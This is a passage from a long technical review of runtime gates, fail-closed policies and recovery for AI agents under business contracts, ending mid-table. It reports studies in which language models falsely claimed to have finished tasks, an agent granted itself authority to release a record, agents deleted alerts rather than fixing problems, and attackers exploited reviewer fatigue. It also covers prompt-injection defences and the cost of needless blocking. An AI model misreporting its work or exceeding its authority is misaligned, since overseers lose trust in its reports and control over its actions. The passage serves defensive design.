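FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to check an action, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the overhead of enforcement comes from what the agent does after a denial.

| Experiment | Extra cost with enforcement |
|---|---|
| Evacuation simulation (Kekatos and colleagues) | Median of two more tool calls and one more round of planning |
| Customer service (Palumbo and colleagues) | Under 7% in average running time and under 4% in model fees |
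| Drug research (Palumbo and colleagues) | About 13% more time and 20% more in model fees |
| Programming under the strictest policy (Davidovich and colleagues) | 16% to 167% more per task, depending on the agent |

In the programming results, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least under restrictions, but its cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose by only 16%, but its success rate fell by 18 points. The ranking of the two therefore depends on whether the comparison uses success or cost, and it could change again under a different policy.

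The legitimate work that the gate blocks can be a greater loss than either. Palumbo and colleagues compared two FORGE policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. The first policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The second checked whether the user had asked for the action and where details such as the recipient had come from.

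With AgentDojo's own defence also switched on, both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, but they differed widely in how many ordinary tasks agents completed. Agents completed 33.2% under the first policy and 62.5% under the second, compared with 83.7% with the built-in defence alone.

Enforcement can even interfere mainly with ordinary cases. In a small test by Kekatos and colleagues with a language model, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls in runs without an attack and 2.4 in runs with one. In their automatically generated tests, another fault made the gate reject all 33 legitimate requests of one type. Two parts of the program had recorded the same permission under different names, which the hand-written tests had missed.

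### How far the results carry over to business

None of these experiments measured recovery in a working business. Three of them use the same customer-service benchmark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three independent settings. Reddy and colleagues also wrote their gates from the same policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gates may perform worse on new cases.

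Random variation also affects completion rates. In *LEANGUARD*, the largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%). It completed 43 tasks only without explanations, but in 35 of these, the run with explanations turned on contained no denial, so the model never saw an explanation. Those 35 failures must have had another cause, such as a different turn in the conversation. Each task had only one run per arrangement, and such accidents can shift the totals by several points.

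The evacuation planner's perfect record on solvable cases is even weaker evidence of how often a language model would recover, because the planner's programmers had told it how to respond to each type of refusal, whereas a language model has to work this out. The record does show that the gate left a route open whenever one existed.

Simulations also leave out much of the delay and expense of waiting for people. In *LEANGUARD*, a language model replaced the screen where customers confirm an action. Real customers may take a day to answer or never do so, and an underwriter's time costs more than an extra tool call. The small percentages in the table therefore exclude the most expensive part of many business recoveries.

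The absence of violations carries over better because it follows from how a gate works, but only if every route to the action passes through the gate. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a protected record somewhere without the relevant check, and an agent that could grant itself the authority to release a record and then release it. They fixed both problems, but a review of the gate's rules alone would not have revealed either one, because the rules were correct.

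An organisation can get more relevant figures from its own history. A lender could replay past applications that its gate rejected, use a solver to sort them into solvable and infeasible cases, and measure both rates. The sample would have to be large. *LEANGUARD* needed more than 500 denied actions in each arrangement to distinguish a recovery rate of 5.5% from one of 9.1%. With only 50 rejected applications, those rates would give about three and five recoveries.

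## What does failing closed require, and when is stopping itself a breach?

A contract that contains duties as well as prohibitions can make inaction a breach. For example, an agent may have to pay an invoice by Friday or answer a complaint within two weeks. Withholding the action may be safe before the deadline but a breach after it, so a system that fails closed has to track how long it can stay stopped.

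### When doing nothing breaks the contract

Suppose the lender's contract also requires that every applicant get an answer within ten working days. In the variant with the $25,000 minimum, no loan complies, so the gate withholds every offer. A system that only withholds offers would then breach the contract on the eleventh working day.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, state the condition for safe waiting exactly. Suppose the software checks the situation at intervals of length p. It may wait in state s only if

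C(s′) holds for every state s′ that can arise within time p while the software does nothing,

where C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract. The possible states include changes that other people cause, such as a price rise or a cancelled booking, as well as the passing of time. If the present state complies but one of the possible next states does not, the software has to act before its next check.

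The organisation also needs a way to check whether the agent has met a duty, because the agent's own report is weak evidence. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) reports a test of such a check, using agents that copied or deleted files across several storage sites. Each contract stated the required result and the deadline, and named the agent as the responsible party. A separate program checked the sites every 3 seconds for 30 seconds and returned a verdict of Fulfilled, Violated or NotDetermined.

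The agent missed the deadline in 23 of 56 ordinary copying runs, although nobody had introduced a fault. Some models gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call but changed nothing, so the job would have appeared to be under way to an agent that checked only the response. When the researchers let an agent report success only after a Fulfilled verdict, it eventually completed all the ordinary tasks they included.

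Succeeding late does not cancel the missed deadline. If a second attempt works, the first keeps its Violated verdict and the record shows both. A lender that answers on the twelfth day has still broken the ten-day term.

Agents can also drop a duty while repairing something else. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives the example of a father who is due to collect Grandma for Thanksgiving dinner on his way home from the airport. His flight is late, so a language model reorganises the afternoon's driving. Every trip in the new plan is correctly formatted, but nobody collects Grandma. A gate that checked each trip separately would not detect a missing trip. The paper's system, also called Mnemosyne, keeps a log of accepted commitments and rejects a plan that silently drops one.

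### Agreeing the fallback in advance

When the agent cannot reach its goal and waiting will soon become a breach, it needs another compliant way to end the task. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties agree on one before work starts. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family places the agency's €300 fee in escrow.

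A trusted program called the Airlock holds the money and the passport. For every tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the terms for every result the tool's description allows. The Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it.

The contract can end in three ways:

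- Void: the conditions for starting were not met, perhaps because the escrow never arrived. The agent makes no calls, and the Airlock returns whatever it holds.
- Settled: the agent proves that the hotel is booked and the visa granted. The Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again.
- Terminated: the consulate refuses the visa, or the 30-day limit approaches. The Airlock refunds the family.

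The agent has no part in termination, so it cannot prevent it by stalling. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that reads the current state and then waits, makes a repair or terminates the contract. The deadline is one of the terms:

C(x, t, ℓ) = (B(x) and t ≤ d) or ℓ ≠ ongoing.

Here x is the record of the task, B(x) means that the business terms hold, t is the time, d is the deadline and ℓ is the contract's status. A contract that is still ongoing after its deadline is in breach, so the routine must start early enough to finish by then. Suppose the deadline is 17:00, a refund can take two hours, and the routine runs every 30 minutes. At 14:30 it can still wait, because the next check, at 15:00, will leave exactly two hours. At 15:00 it must start the refund. The deadline term also blocks any tool call that might run past the deadline, since the agent cannot prove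 that such a call complies.

The main theorem promises that the business terms hold in the world for as long as the contract runs, and that a contract with a deadline begins to settle or terminate by then. This holds even if the agent is hostile. It rests on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do.
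- The control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant.
- The Airlock runs as designed, and executes exactly the call that the agent proved safe.
- The records remain a correct description of the world.
- The written terms are strong enough to give the protection that the parties want.
- The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock.

The theorem does not guarantee that any particular request will run or that settlement will succeed. The refund will have begun by the deadline, but the bank may still fail to complete it. The theorem also cannot correct bad contract terms. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy it with a useless trip. They have checked their proofs by computer but leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough in real work.

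A lender can use the idea without the proofs. If its system has found no compliant loan by the eighth day, it could pass the file to an underwriter and write to the applicant with a date for the decision. That letter may be enough under some wordings of the term, but not if the term requires a decision within ten days. In that case, the lender has to reserve an underwriter's time before the tenth day.

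### Withholding a decision and deciding "no"

An automatic refusal when time runs out is the easiest fallback to program, but it is usually the wrong one. It closes an application that withholding a decision would have left open, and the applicant may lose the house or car she wanted to buy. If an insurer refuses a claim, the customer may have to pay for the repairs herself. The refusal is an action by the organisation, even if it happened because a program left a field at its default value.

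A refusal should therefore pass through the gate like any other proposed action. The contract can state what evidence a refusal needs, who may issue it and what reason the customer must receive. A crashed gate or an expired timer meets none of these requirements.

In the infeasible loan case, a refusal might well pass the gate, because the arithmetic proves that no loan complies and the contract could allow the agent to decline on that ground. If the credit file is missing, the agent has no such proof, so neither an offer nor a refusal passes. The application then has to stay open until someone obtains the file or takes over the case.

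Software that stores the decision as a yes-or-no field records every case without a yes as a no. Like the three-result checks described earlier, the stored decision needs a third value. Orzechowski and colleagues use NotDetermined, which is separate from Violated, but they tested it on file operations, not loans or claims.

### What a stop should leave behind

Someone will eventually have to finish or close a stopped case, often without having seen it before. For that, a sound stop needs to leave:

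- no side effects that nobody approved
- a reason that names the failed term or the missing fact
- an owner with the authority to take the next step
- a deadline for that step, and a rule for what happens if nobody takes it
- a record that other programs must read before they continue the work.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery* has a more detailed list of what to include when handing a task to a person: the requests already sent, their known effects, the possibilities that remain open, the duties still to perform, the permitted next actions, and the time and money already spent. The remaining duties are easy to forget. An owner who reads only "payment failed" won't know that the customer must hear from the lender by Friday.

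The record also has to survive attempts to fix the problem. If an agent simply deletes an alert, anyone who only counts alerts will think the problem was fixed. Chang and Geng therefore accept a repair only if a check confirms that it solved the problem, or if the evidence of the problem remains available. Otherwise, the gate rejects or escalates the repair.

Side effects are the hardest item on the list because a call that passes the gate can do more than it appears to. Suppose a business approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent makes exactly that change, and the database reports success. But the change also activates a trigger, a rule the database runs automatically after certain changes, and the trigger creates a notification that nobody approved.

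Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch for this problem. Before the action runs, the application lists the changes that it approves. EffectMatch makes the change in a private transaction, which no other program can see and which it can still cancel. It then compares everything that actually changed with the approved list. There are three possible results:

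- Exact: the changes match the approval, so EffectMatch saves them.
- Diverged: something is missing, extra or different, so it cancels the whole transaction.
- Indeterminate: it cannot establish everything that changed, so it does not treat the action as a success.

With invoice 4711, it cancels both the payment status and the notification. The stop therefore leaves the database as it was.

Checking the call beforehand isn't enough, because a clean task and a faulty one can look identical until they run. Researchers made 38 such pairs, and the faulty task in each had a hidden effect. A reviewer that sees only the description has to treat both tasks in a pair alike, so if it allows the clean one, it also allows the faulty one. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 of the clean tasks and withheld 30. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the clean task from the faulty one in all 38 pairs.

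The largest test used 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times. It compared EffectMatch with two simpler arrangements, one that saved every result and one that discarded the result whenever a tool reported an error.

| | Save everything | Discard after an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved, no fault added | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
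| Wrong results saved, one change left out | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| Wrong results saved, one change made twice | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

Discarding the result after every error also lost 21 correct results, because an agent can recover from an error. These figures somewhat overstate EffectMatch's performance, since it could compare results with those of earlier correct runs. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, where the approved changes were worked out from the requests and business rules alone, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results. An organisation would have to work out the approved changes for each kind of action it wanted to protect, which may be the method's biggest drawback.

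EffectMatch also cannot undo a change that another company's service has already made. In a test with GitHub, it detected all 40 unexpected changes to issue titles and blocked the next step each time, but the changed titles stayed in place.

### Temporary blocks and permanent denials

Recording the wrong reason for a stop can do harm of its own. Suppose a credit bureau's service is down from 14:00 to 14:20 and an application arrives at 14:05. The lender's system is right to block the loan. But if it stores the result as "declined", the block outlasts the outage. A retry at 15:00 may stop because of the recorded refusal, and another department may later treat the applicant as someone the lender has turned down.

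"Bureau unavailable at 14:05, check again at 14:30" is accurate and expires by itself. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, say that reliable software must keep an unavailable service distinguishable from an empty result. Song requires the same of evidence.

The recovery procedure described earlier keeps such a proposal off the rejected list, and the system repeats every check when the service returns. An approval can also stop being valid during the outage, for example if the business approves a payment to a supplier and then blocks that supplier. EffectMatch ties each approval to the state in which the application gave it, and each approval works only once.

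A temporary block can occur even after an action has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues ended the program at different moments and started new programs to continue the work. In 90 runs, the first program had saved the correct business result but ended before saving the final record. The new programs did not proceed in any of these runs. This was right because they had no confirmation that the action was finished. But a label such as "failed" would have been false and might have led someone to repeat the action.

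### When a task stops halfway

A database transaction can often cancel several changes together. An agent usually cannot do this when its task involves a bank, an email service and a customer file, because no single program controls all three. If the agent stops after the second step, the first two steps remain in effect.

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, a method for handling long database transactions. A saga divides the work into smaller transactions and gives each a compensating action. If one transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for those it has already completed. Programmers normally write these actions in advance, but an agent may invent one when something goes wrong.

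A payment that times out shows why compensation should not be the first response. Suppose the applicant accepts the $24,000 loan. The agent creates the loan account and asks a payment service to send her the money, but no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the service, it may still be in a queue, or the service may have made the payment and the reply was lost. Sending the payment again could pay her twice, and stopping could leave her with a loan but no money.

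The following procedure applies the principles in *Evidence-Guided Recovery* to this case.

1. Before sending the request, save the payment instruction with an idempotency key. This is a label that stays the same if the agent repeats the request, so that the service can recognise the repeat and pay only once.
2. After the timeout, record the payment as unknown. Hold any step that depends on it, such as telling the customer that the money has arrived, and continue with duties that do not.
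3. Ask the service whether it made the payment. If it gives a final confirmation, record it and go to step 7.
4. If it finds no payment, work out whether that answer is conclusive. Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within ten minutes or never, and that its records are at most two minutes behind. An answer of "not found" is then conclusive only after twelve minutes.
5. Repeat the request under the same key only if the key is still valid and the service promises to ignore duplicates. If the key has expired, a repeat is safe only if the agent has established that the first request can no longer take effect.
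6. If neither a query nor a safe repeat can settle the matter before the payment is due, stop and hand the case over with everything known about it.
7. If the customer received the wrong amount, or received it twice, propose a compensating action such as recovering the surplus. Close the task only when the evidence shows that the result is correct and that no pending request can change it.

The payment service has to provide most of what this procedure needs. Saving a key on the lender's side doesn't help if the service ignores it. Permission to pay can also expire while a request is in the queue. If the contract requires permission at the moment the money moves, only the payment service can enforce that, because the lender may have no way to recall a request that the service has accepted.

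Compensation goes through the gate because it can break the contract too. Recovering $24,000 from a customer's account may exceed the agent's authority, and it would be a serious mistake if the second payment never happened. The recovery request can also time out, and the agent then has to return to step 2 and treat the recovery as the action whose outcome is unknown. Zhang and colleagues treat each retry or compensation as a new business effect that needs new approval.

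Other steps may also depend on the one the agent wants to reverse. Chang and Geng's gate rejects a compensation that would leave such steps without support, as when a shop tries to cancel a reservation after shipping goods that depended on it. Some effects cannot be reversed at all. For example, if a customer has read a message, deleting the record of that message does not undo the reading.

### How much recovery adds to stopping

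*Evidence-Guided Recovery* compared five strategies in 37 simulated situations, including delayed payments, expired keys and partly finished batches. All five used the same safety check. A task counted as complete only if the available evidence proved that the goal had been met safely and would stay met.

| Strategy | Tasks completed | Simulated fees | Time spent choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
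| Stop immediately | 2 of 37 | 0 | 0.02 seconds |
| Check first, then wait if necessary | 28 of 37 | 191 | 0.13 seconds |
| Follow rules based on what each service supports | 28 of 37 | 192 | 0.14 seconds |
| Choose the best single next step | 28 of 37 | 195 | 0.13 seconds |
| Plan several steps ahead | 28 of 37 | 188 | 9.53 seconds |

Stopping immediately completed only the two tasks that were already provably finished. In seven others, the goal had also been met by the deadline, but the system stopped without checking and so could not confirm it. The shared safety check kept every strategy from introducing a new violation, so stopping immediately was no safer here than careful recovery. Planning ahead saved four units in fees compared with the capability rules but took nearly 70 times as long to choose actions, so simple rules look like the better starting point.

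Language models did worse when they had to choose the actions themselves. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 of the same situations, for 58 attempts in each condition. With only the evidence and a description of the permitted actions, they completed 9 of the 58. When the planner also recommended a next action, they completed 30 (p = 0.008). With the recommendations, the safety check blocked 123 unsafe proposals, down from 317, and the models falsely claimed to have finished 76 times, down from 218.

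The experiment did not test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped as much. The setting was also easier than real use, because the planner had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, and only the actual outcome was hidden. A real payment service can fail in ways nobody has listed. The models had not seen these situations before, but the researchers had used the same families of tasks while developing the planner.

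Mnemosyne provides some evidence about repairs that language models write during a task. Four models submitted 40 repairs. The gate accepted 24 and rejected 16, and no invalid change was saved. But Chang and Geng did not test timeouts or failed calls to outside services, so their results do not cover the payment case.

Even the best strategies in *Evidence-Guided Recovery* left nine of the 37 tasks unfinished. In one, the payment or other effect had happened, but the service offered no way to confirm it. In another, the effect occurred after permission had expired, so it met the goal but breached the contract. The software handed six of the nine to a person, and the study did not simulate what that person would do.

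## When should a system act on a recovered answer, ask a person, or stop?

In the first variant of the loan example, recovery produces a $24,000 loan that passes the gate. The lender's system can offer it immediately, ask an underwriter to review it first, or withhold it. In the second variant nothing passes, so the system can only stop or ask someone. Each policy has a good argument for it, but that argument depends on conditions that some cases don't meet.

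### Stopping, and when delay does the damage

The usual argument for stopping is that people can reverse a wrong block more easily than a wrong action. Marín and Chaudhary, who also oppose loosening limits automatically, argue this strongly. If a system blocks a legitimate operation, a person can review and revise the decision, but if it allows a harmful one, the data has already leaked or the fraudulent payment has settled. They believe tuning can't remove this difference between the two errors.

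In contrast, their own system, RiskGate, penalises a wrong block more than a missed anomaly. One component learns its alarm thresholds from rewards of 1.5 for a correct block, 0.5 for a correct permission, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a wrong block. Taken at face value, these rewards make blocking the better choice only when an operation is more likely than not to be harmful.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses very different penalties for the actions of coding agents. It assigns 50 to letting a forbidden action run and 1 to sending an action to a person, whether forbidden or harmless. If an action must be either forbidden or harmless, asking is worthwhile once the chance that it is forbidden exceeds 2%. Both sets of numbers were chosen rather than measured, so an organisation can't decide how cautious to be from the asymmetry alone.

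The asymmetry can also disappear when delay does irreversible harm. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, lists delayed care, denied service and downtime among the harms that failing closed can cause, though he does not measure them. Suppose an agent that reorders a patient's medicine blocks an order on Friday evening because a record failed to load. A person approves the order on Monday, but that cannot undo the two days of doses the patient has already missed.

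An organisation therefore has to ask whether it could undo a wrong action and, separately, whether it could undo the harm from waiting.

| Wrong action reversible? | Harm from delay reversible? | Example | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Filing an internal note | Whichever is cheaper |
| No | Yes | Paying a supplier whose bank details have just changed | Stop and ask |
| Yes | No | Reserving the last seat on a flight, with free cancellation | Act, if the reservation passes the gate |
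| No | No | Ordering urgent medicine when the allergy record is missing | Have a qualified person on call beforehand |

### Keeping the service running

The argument for continuing is that an imperfect answer is often more useful than none. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies this to a software layer that checks every call to a language model. "DbC" stands for design by contract, Meyer's method. A programmer writes conditions for the input and the output. If an output fails, the layer sends the accumulated error messages back to the model and prompts it to correct the output, up to a set number of attempts.

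If the conditions still fail, the program continues by design. Its original method runs whether or not validation succeeded, and it can return either the raw output or a safe default of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei describes this as a fall from verified to "best-effort" behaviour.

Acting on a recovered answer makes sense when a person will read the output and nothing else depends on it. For example, a draft summary of a customer's complaint is still useful even if it exceeds its word limit. The contract's conditions may also be flawed, and Leoveanu-Condrei warns that badly specified contracts can make agents brittle.

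But if another program acts on the output, returning it after a failed check is failing open. A default of the right type can be just as dangerous, as when the failed credit lookup became zero debts. Meyer's rule was stricter and required a routine that could not fulfil its contract to report failure to its caller. A lender could use best-effort output for drafts, label it as unverified, and still require a check to pass before every tool call. Leoveanu-Condrei reports no experiments, so we don't know how much service the design preserves or how many errors it lets through.

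### What a person can add

A person may have authority or facts that the system lacks. An underwriter might be allowed to approve loans above the agent's limit, or might phone the applicant and learn that she paid off a credit card last week. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also allows another agent or an external workflow to answer an escalation, so an organisation that wants a person to decide has to specify that.

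An approval should supply the missing authority without cancelling the other checks. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) ranks the possible results from allow to review to deny, and the most restrictive one applies. A "review" result creates a draft that cannot run. If someone approves the draft, the software must reload the current facts and decide again.

Zhu and Wang's formula assigns "review" to every use of a high-risk tool, so repeating the calculation after each approval would send the action back to review forever. The formula doesn't prevent this loop, so the software has to count the recorded approval as a new fact that satisfies only the review requirement. Zhu and Wang tested draft creation but not the later approval step.

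### Why a large penalty is not a hard limit

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) explains why a system can go wrong if it scores every outcome, including a breach, and chooses the action with the best expected score. SARC is a design for agent software with three kinds of rules: hard, soft and escalation. It tests hard rules before or during an action and soft rules during or after it, and uses escalation rules to decide when to involve a person.

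His counterexample has two actions. The safe one earns nothing. The risky one earns G with probability 1 − ε and breaks a hard limit with probability ε, which costs a penalty M. The risky action has an expected value of

(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). So for any finite penalty, there is some chance of breach small enough that the system will prefer the risky action. If the gain is $300 and the penalty is $20,000, the system accepts any risk below about 1.5%. Raising the penalty to $1 million lowers that threshold to about 0.03%, but never to zero.

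Besanson claims only that such cases exist. If a proposal is certain to breach the contract, as the $30,000 loan is, any penalty larger than the possible gain rules it out. An organisation that knew the smallest risk it would ever face could also set a large enough penalty. In practice, it would have to know every possible gain and risk in advance, while a gate that tests the 40% cap works without that information.

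Besanson's alternative is to forbid any action with any chance of a breach. Taken literally, this would stop all lending, because any credit file might contain an error. A hard limit is workable if it applies to the recorded facts and the organisation separately decides how much risk of error in those facts it will tolerate. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, SARC allowed no hard violations when its checks were exact. When he added errors to the checks, violations rose with the error rate, not with the number of opportunities to break a rule.

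Adding up risk scores creates a similar problem. Zabolotnii describes a software vendor's introductory example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other two risks are zero, so it gets through. He tested the vendor's weights and threshold on constructed faults in a coding agent's work. The weighted score let through 56 of the 63 faults that the policy required the system to block, while separate mandatory gates let through none.

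The score could match the gates exactly, but only if its threshold was no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single warning blocked the action. When another company's model wrote new test cases without seeing the gates, both the gates and the tuned score let through 35 of 79 faults. Some of these were mislabelled or outside the gates' scope, but 16 of the remaining 62 were real misses, which a better rule for combining warnings could not have caught because no check produced a warning.

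### Comparing the options that remain

The system should therefore apply the hard checks first and use costs to rank only the options that pass them. Suppose the $24,000 loan has passed every check. Let V be the value to the lender of making the loan, L the loss if it turns out to breach the contract, and p the chance that it does, perhaps because the credit file omits a debt. An underwriter's review costs $60 and catches three-quarters of such breaches. Stopping costs $50 in wasted work and lost goodwill. With V = $300 and L = $20,000, the options compare as follows.

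| | Act now | Ask an underwriter | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | V − pL | V − 60 − pL/4 | −50 |
| If p = 2% | −$100 | $140 | −$50 |
| If p = 0.1% | $280 | $235 | −$50 |

At 2%, review is best, and if no underwriter is available, stopping is better than acting. At 0.1%, the review costs more than the breaches it would prevent, so the lender should make the offer immediately. (The formula slightly overstates the value of review, because it still counts V for loans that the underwriter rejects.)

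With these figures, acting is best when p is below 0.4%, review is best between 0.4% and 5.8%, and stopping is best above that. Without a reviewer, acting is better than stopping until p reaches 1.75%. So when p is between 0.4% and 1.75%, the system should ask for review if someone is free to check and otherwise act alone. It may act alone only if the contract makes review optional, because acting without a required review fails a hard check.

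The answer also depends on whose losses the lender counts. The $50 cost of stopping covers only the lender's own losses. If the delay would also cost the applicant a deposit, and the lender counts that loss, stopping might cost $500. At p = 2%, with no reviewer and no duty to review, acting would then be the better choice, at −$100.

The value of p is the hardest to obtain. It should come from past cases rather than from the agent's own confidence. Zabolotnii allows an agent's confidence to reduce its autonomy but never to waive a check. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.4%, the lender would need about 750 similar past loans with no breaches.

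Loans found through recovery also need their own breach-rate estimate. Suppose a gate wrongly passes 1% of non-compliant proposals. In an infeasible case, an agent that makes one proposal has a 1% chance of getting a non-compliant loan through. If it makes five, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance is about 4.9%. Because repeated attempts are more likely to hit one of the gate's mistakes, breach rates measured on first proposals may be too low for recovered loans.

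### The queue for a reviewer

The $60 price of a review assumes that an underwriter is free. Besanson treats escalation as a queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ is the number that one reviewer can handle, the average wait before the review starts is

(λ/μ) ÷ (μ − λ).

For a reviewer who takes ten minutes per case on average, μ is 6.

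| Escalations per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Small increases in escalation can therefore have large effects when reviewers are already busy. In one of Besanson's examples, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, refuses or changes it, and denies it if no one answers within 600 seconds. With the single reviewer above and only three cases an hour, about 61% of orders would not get an answer in time, assuming each stayed in the queue until someone decided it. Most of the resulting denials would be due to staffing rather than problems with the orders.

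Besanson compares the wait with a "reversibility window", the time in which someone could undo the action before the cost of undoing it grows. While the gate is still holding an action, the more useful limit is how long the case can wait before delay does harm. A purchase order may be able to wait a day, but a request to stop a stolen card cannot wait that long.

An organisation can shorten the queue by telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a person. Besanson suggests that, when a queue is saturated, halving escalations this way helps more than hiring. But with one reviewer and five cases an hour, adding a second reviewer reduces the average wait from 50 minutes to about 2, while halving the cases reduces it only to about 7. Telling the agent the rules may still be cheaper than hiring a reviewer.

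Reordering the queue helps less. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents at run time, points out that if demand stays above capacity, the backlog grows in any order. The system then needs to admit fewer cases or add capacity. Always taking the earliest deadline first can also leave cases without an urgent label waiting indefinitely. Any case that overflows the queue or passes its deadline needs an explicit outcome in which the action does not run.

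### How carefully reviewers look

The loan calculation also assumes that the underwriter catches three breaches in four. If she catches only one in four, review at p = 2% is worth −$60, and stopping is the better choice. People can become less careful through fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

Some evidence of this comes from people who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) divided repeat reviewers' decisions into ten bands by experience. From the least to the most experienced band, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

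The agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which work they could trust, so these figures do not prove that the reviewers were careless. Reviews also took longer with experience, perhaps because of a growing backlog. Separating these explanations would require checking whether the additional approvals were mistakes.

Poor approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. An underwriter who sees only "approve loan 8812?" also lacks the information needed to decide.

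Lack of time can lead to the same behaviour even in people who would prefer to be careful. In the mathematical model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who are poor at checking AI output and would otherwise do the task themselves can end up using the output unchecked when their time or attention is tightly limited.

Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue could affect a whole system. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches its capacity, a fixed number of reviews. Its catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, full review let 39% through and the best partial policy let 22% through.

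An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions approved the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that escalated 26% of them blocked it every time until the attacker had sent about 100 routine actions. Turan says that these results follow from his assumptions about fatigue and that he did not test them on people. The simulation still shows why sending everything to a person may not be as cautious as it appears.

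Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might differ more or less. An organisation that wants consistent decisions should give its reviewers written criteria.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk level. When cases exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends putting known errors into the queue and measuring what share of them reviewers catch. The lender could replace the assumed three-quarters in its calculation with that measured share. Automatic rules can handle routine, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers more time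 for irreversible, unusual or high-impact cases.

### When nobody answers

The system needs a rule for reviews that don't arrive in time. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for coordinating agents that write software, lets the organisation choose whether the agent skips the step, aborts the task or proceeds with its best effort. It also suggests passing the request to a second reviewer. Proceeding is reasonable if the agent only asked for advice, such as which of two permitted layouts a user would prefer, but if the contract required approval, proceeding without it is failing open.

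SARC denies the action when time runs out. Besanson's published procedure then ends the whole run, as it does when the gate finds a hard breach. The agent goes back to make another plan only if a person explicitly refuses. A lender that copied this procedure would stop at the $30,000 proposal and never find the $24,000 loan, so it would need to add a recovery step.

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract has a more flexible rule. This policy decides what an agent may do after each step and, like the three-result checks described earlier, lets it act only if every applicable gate passes. One gate covers human review, and it passes only if someone with the right role can answer within the limits on workload, queue length and time. Otherwise the system must do one of two things:

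- Defer: hold the case in a safe state so that it can continue later.
- Stop: end this attempt to act.

Zabolotnii rules out automatic approval in both cases. Deferring works for a loan application that can wait until morning, but not when waiting would itself breach a duty, because the system then has no safe state to stay in. The contract must also name an owner for the fallback.

An approval lapses if the facts, rules or proposed action change before the action runs, but it remains valid if the reviewer becomes unavailable. In 18 short scenarios that Zabolotnii wrote to check these rules, the full policy gave the required result every time. A version that kept approvals valid after such changes got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16.

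A separate test used 24 simulated software projects with 72 attempted actions. The policy matched the labels from two language-model judges on every attempt, and so did an ordinary workflow program with the same rules and records. None of the attempts ended in a deferral, so the test does not show whether the policy handles an unavailable reviewer correctly.

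## How does this work in lending, insurance, banking and care?

Researchers have worked out detailed examples in all four fields. Their evidence comes from simulations, scripted cases and one offline test of a real language model, and none of them tested an agent in a live business.

| Field | What breaks the contract | Recovery | Correct stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
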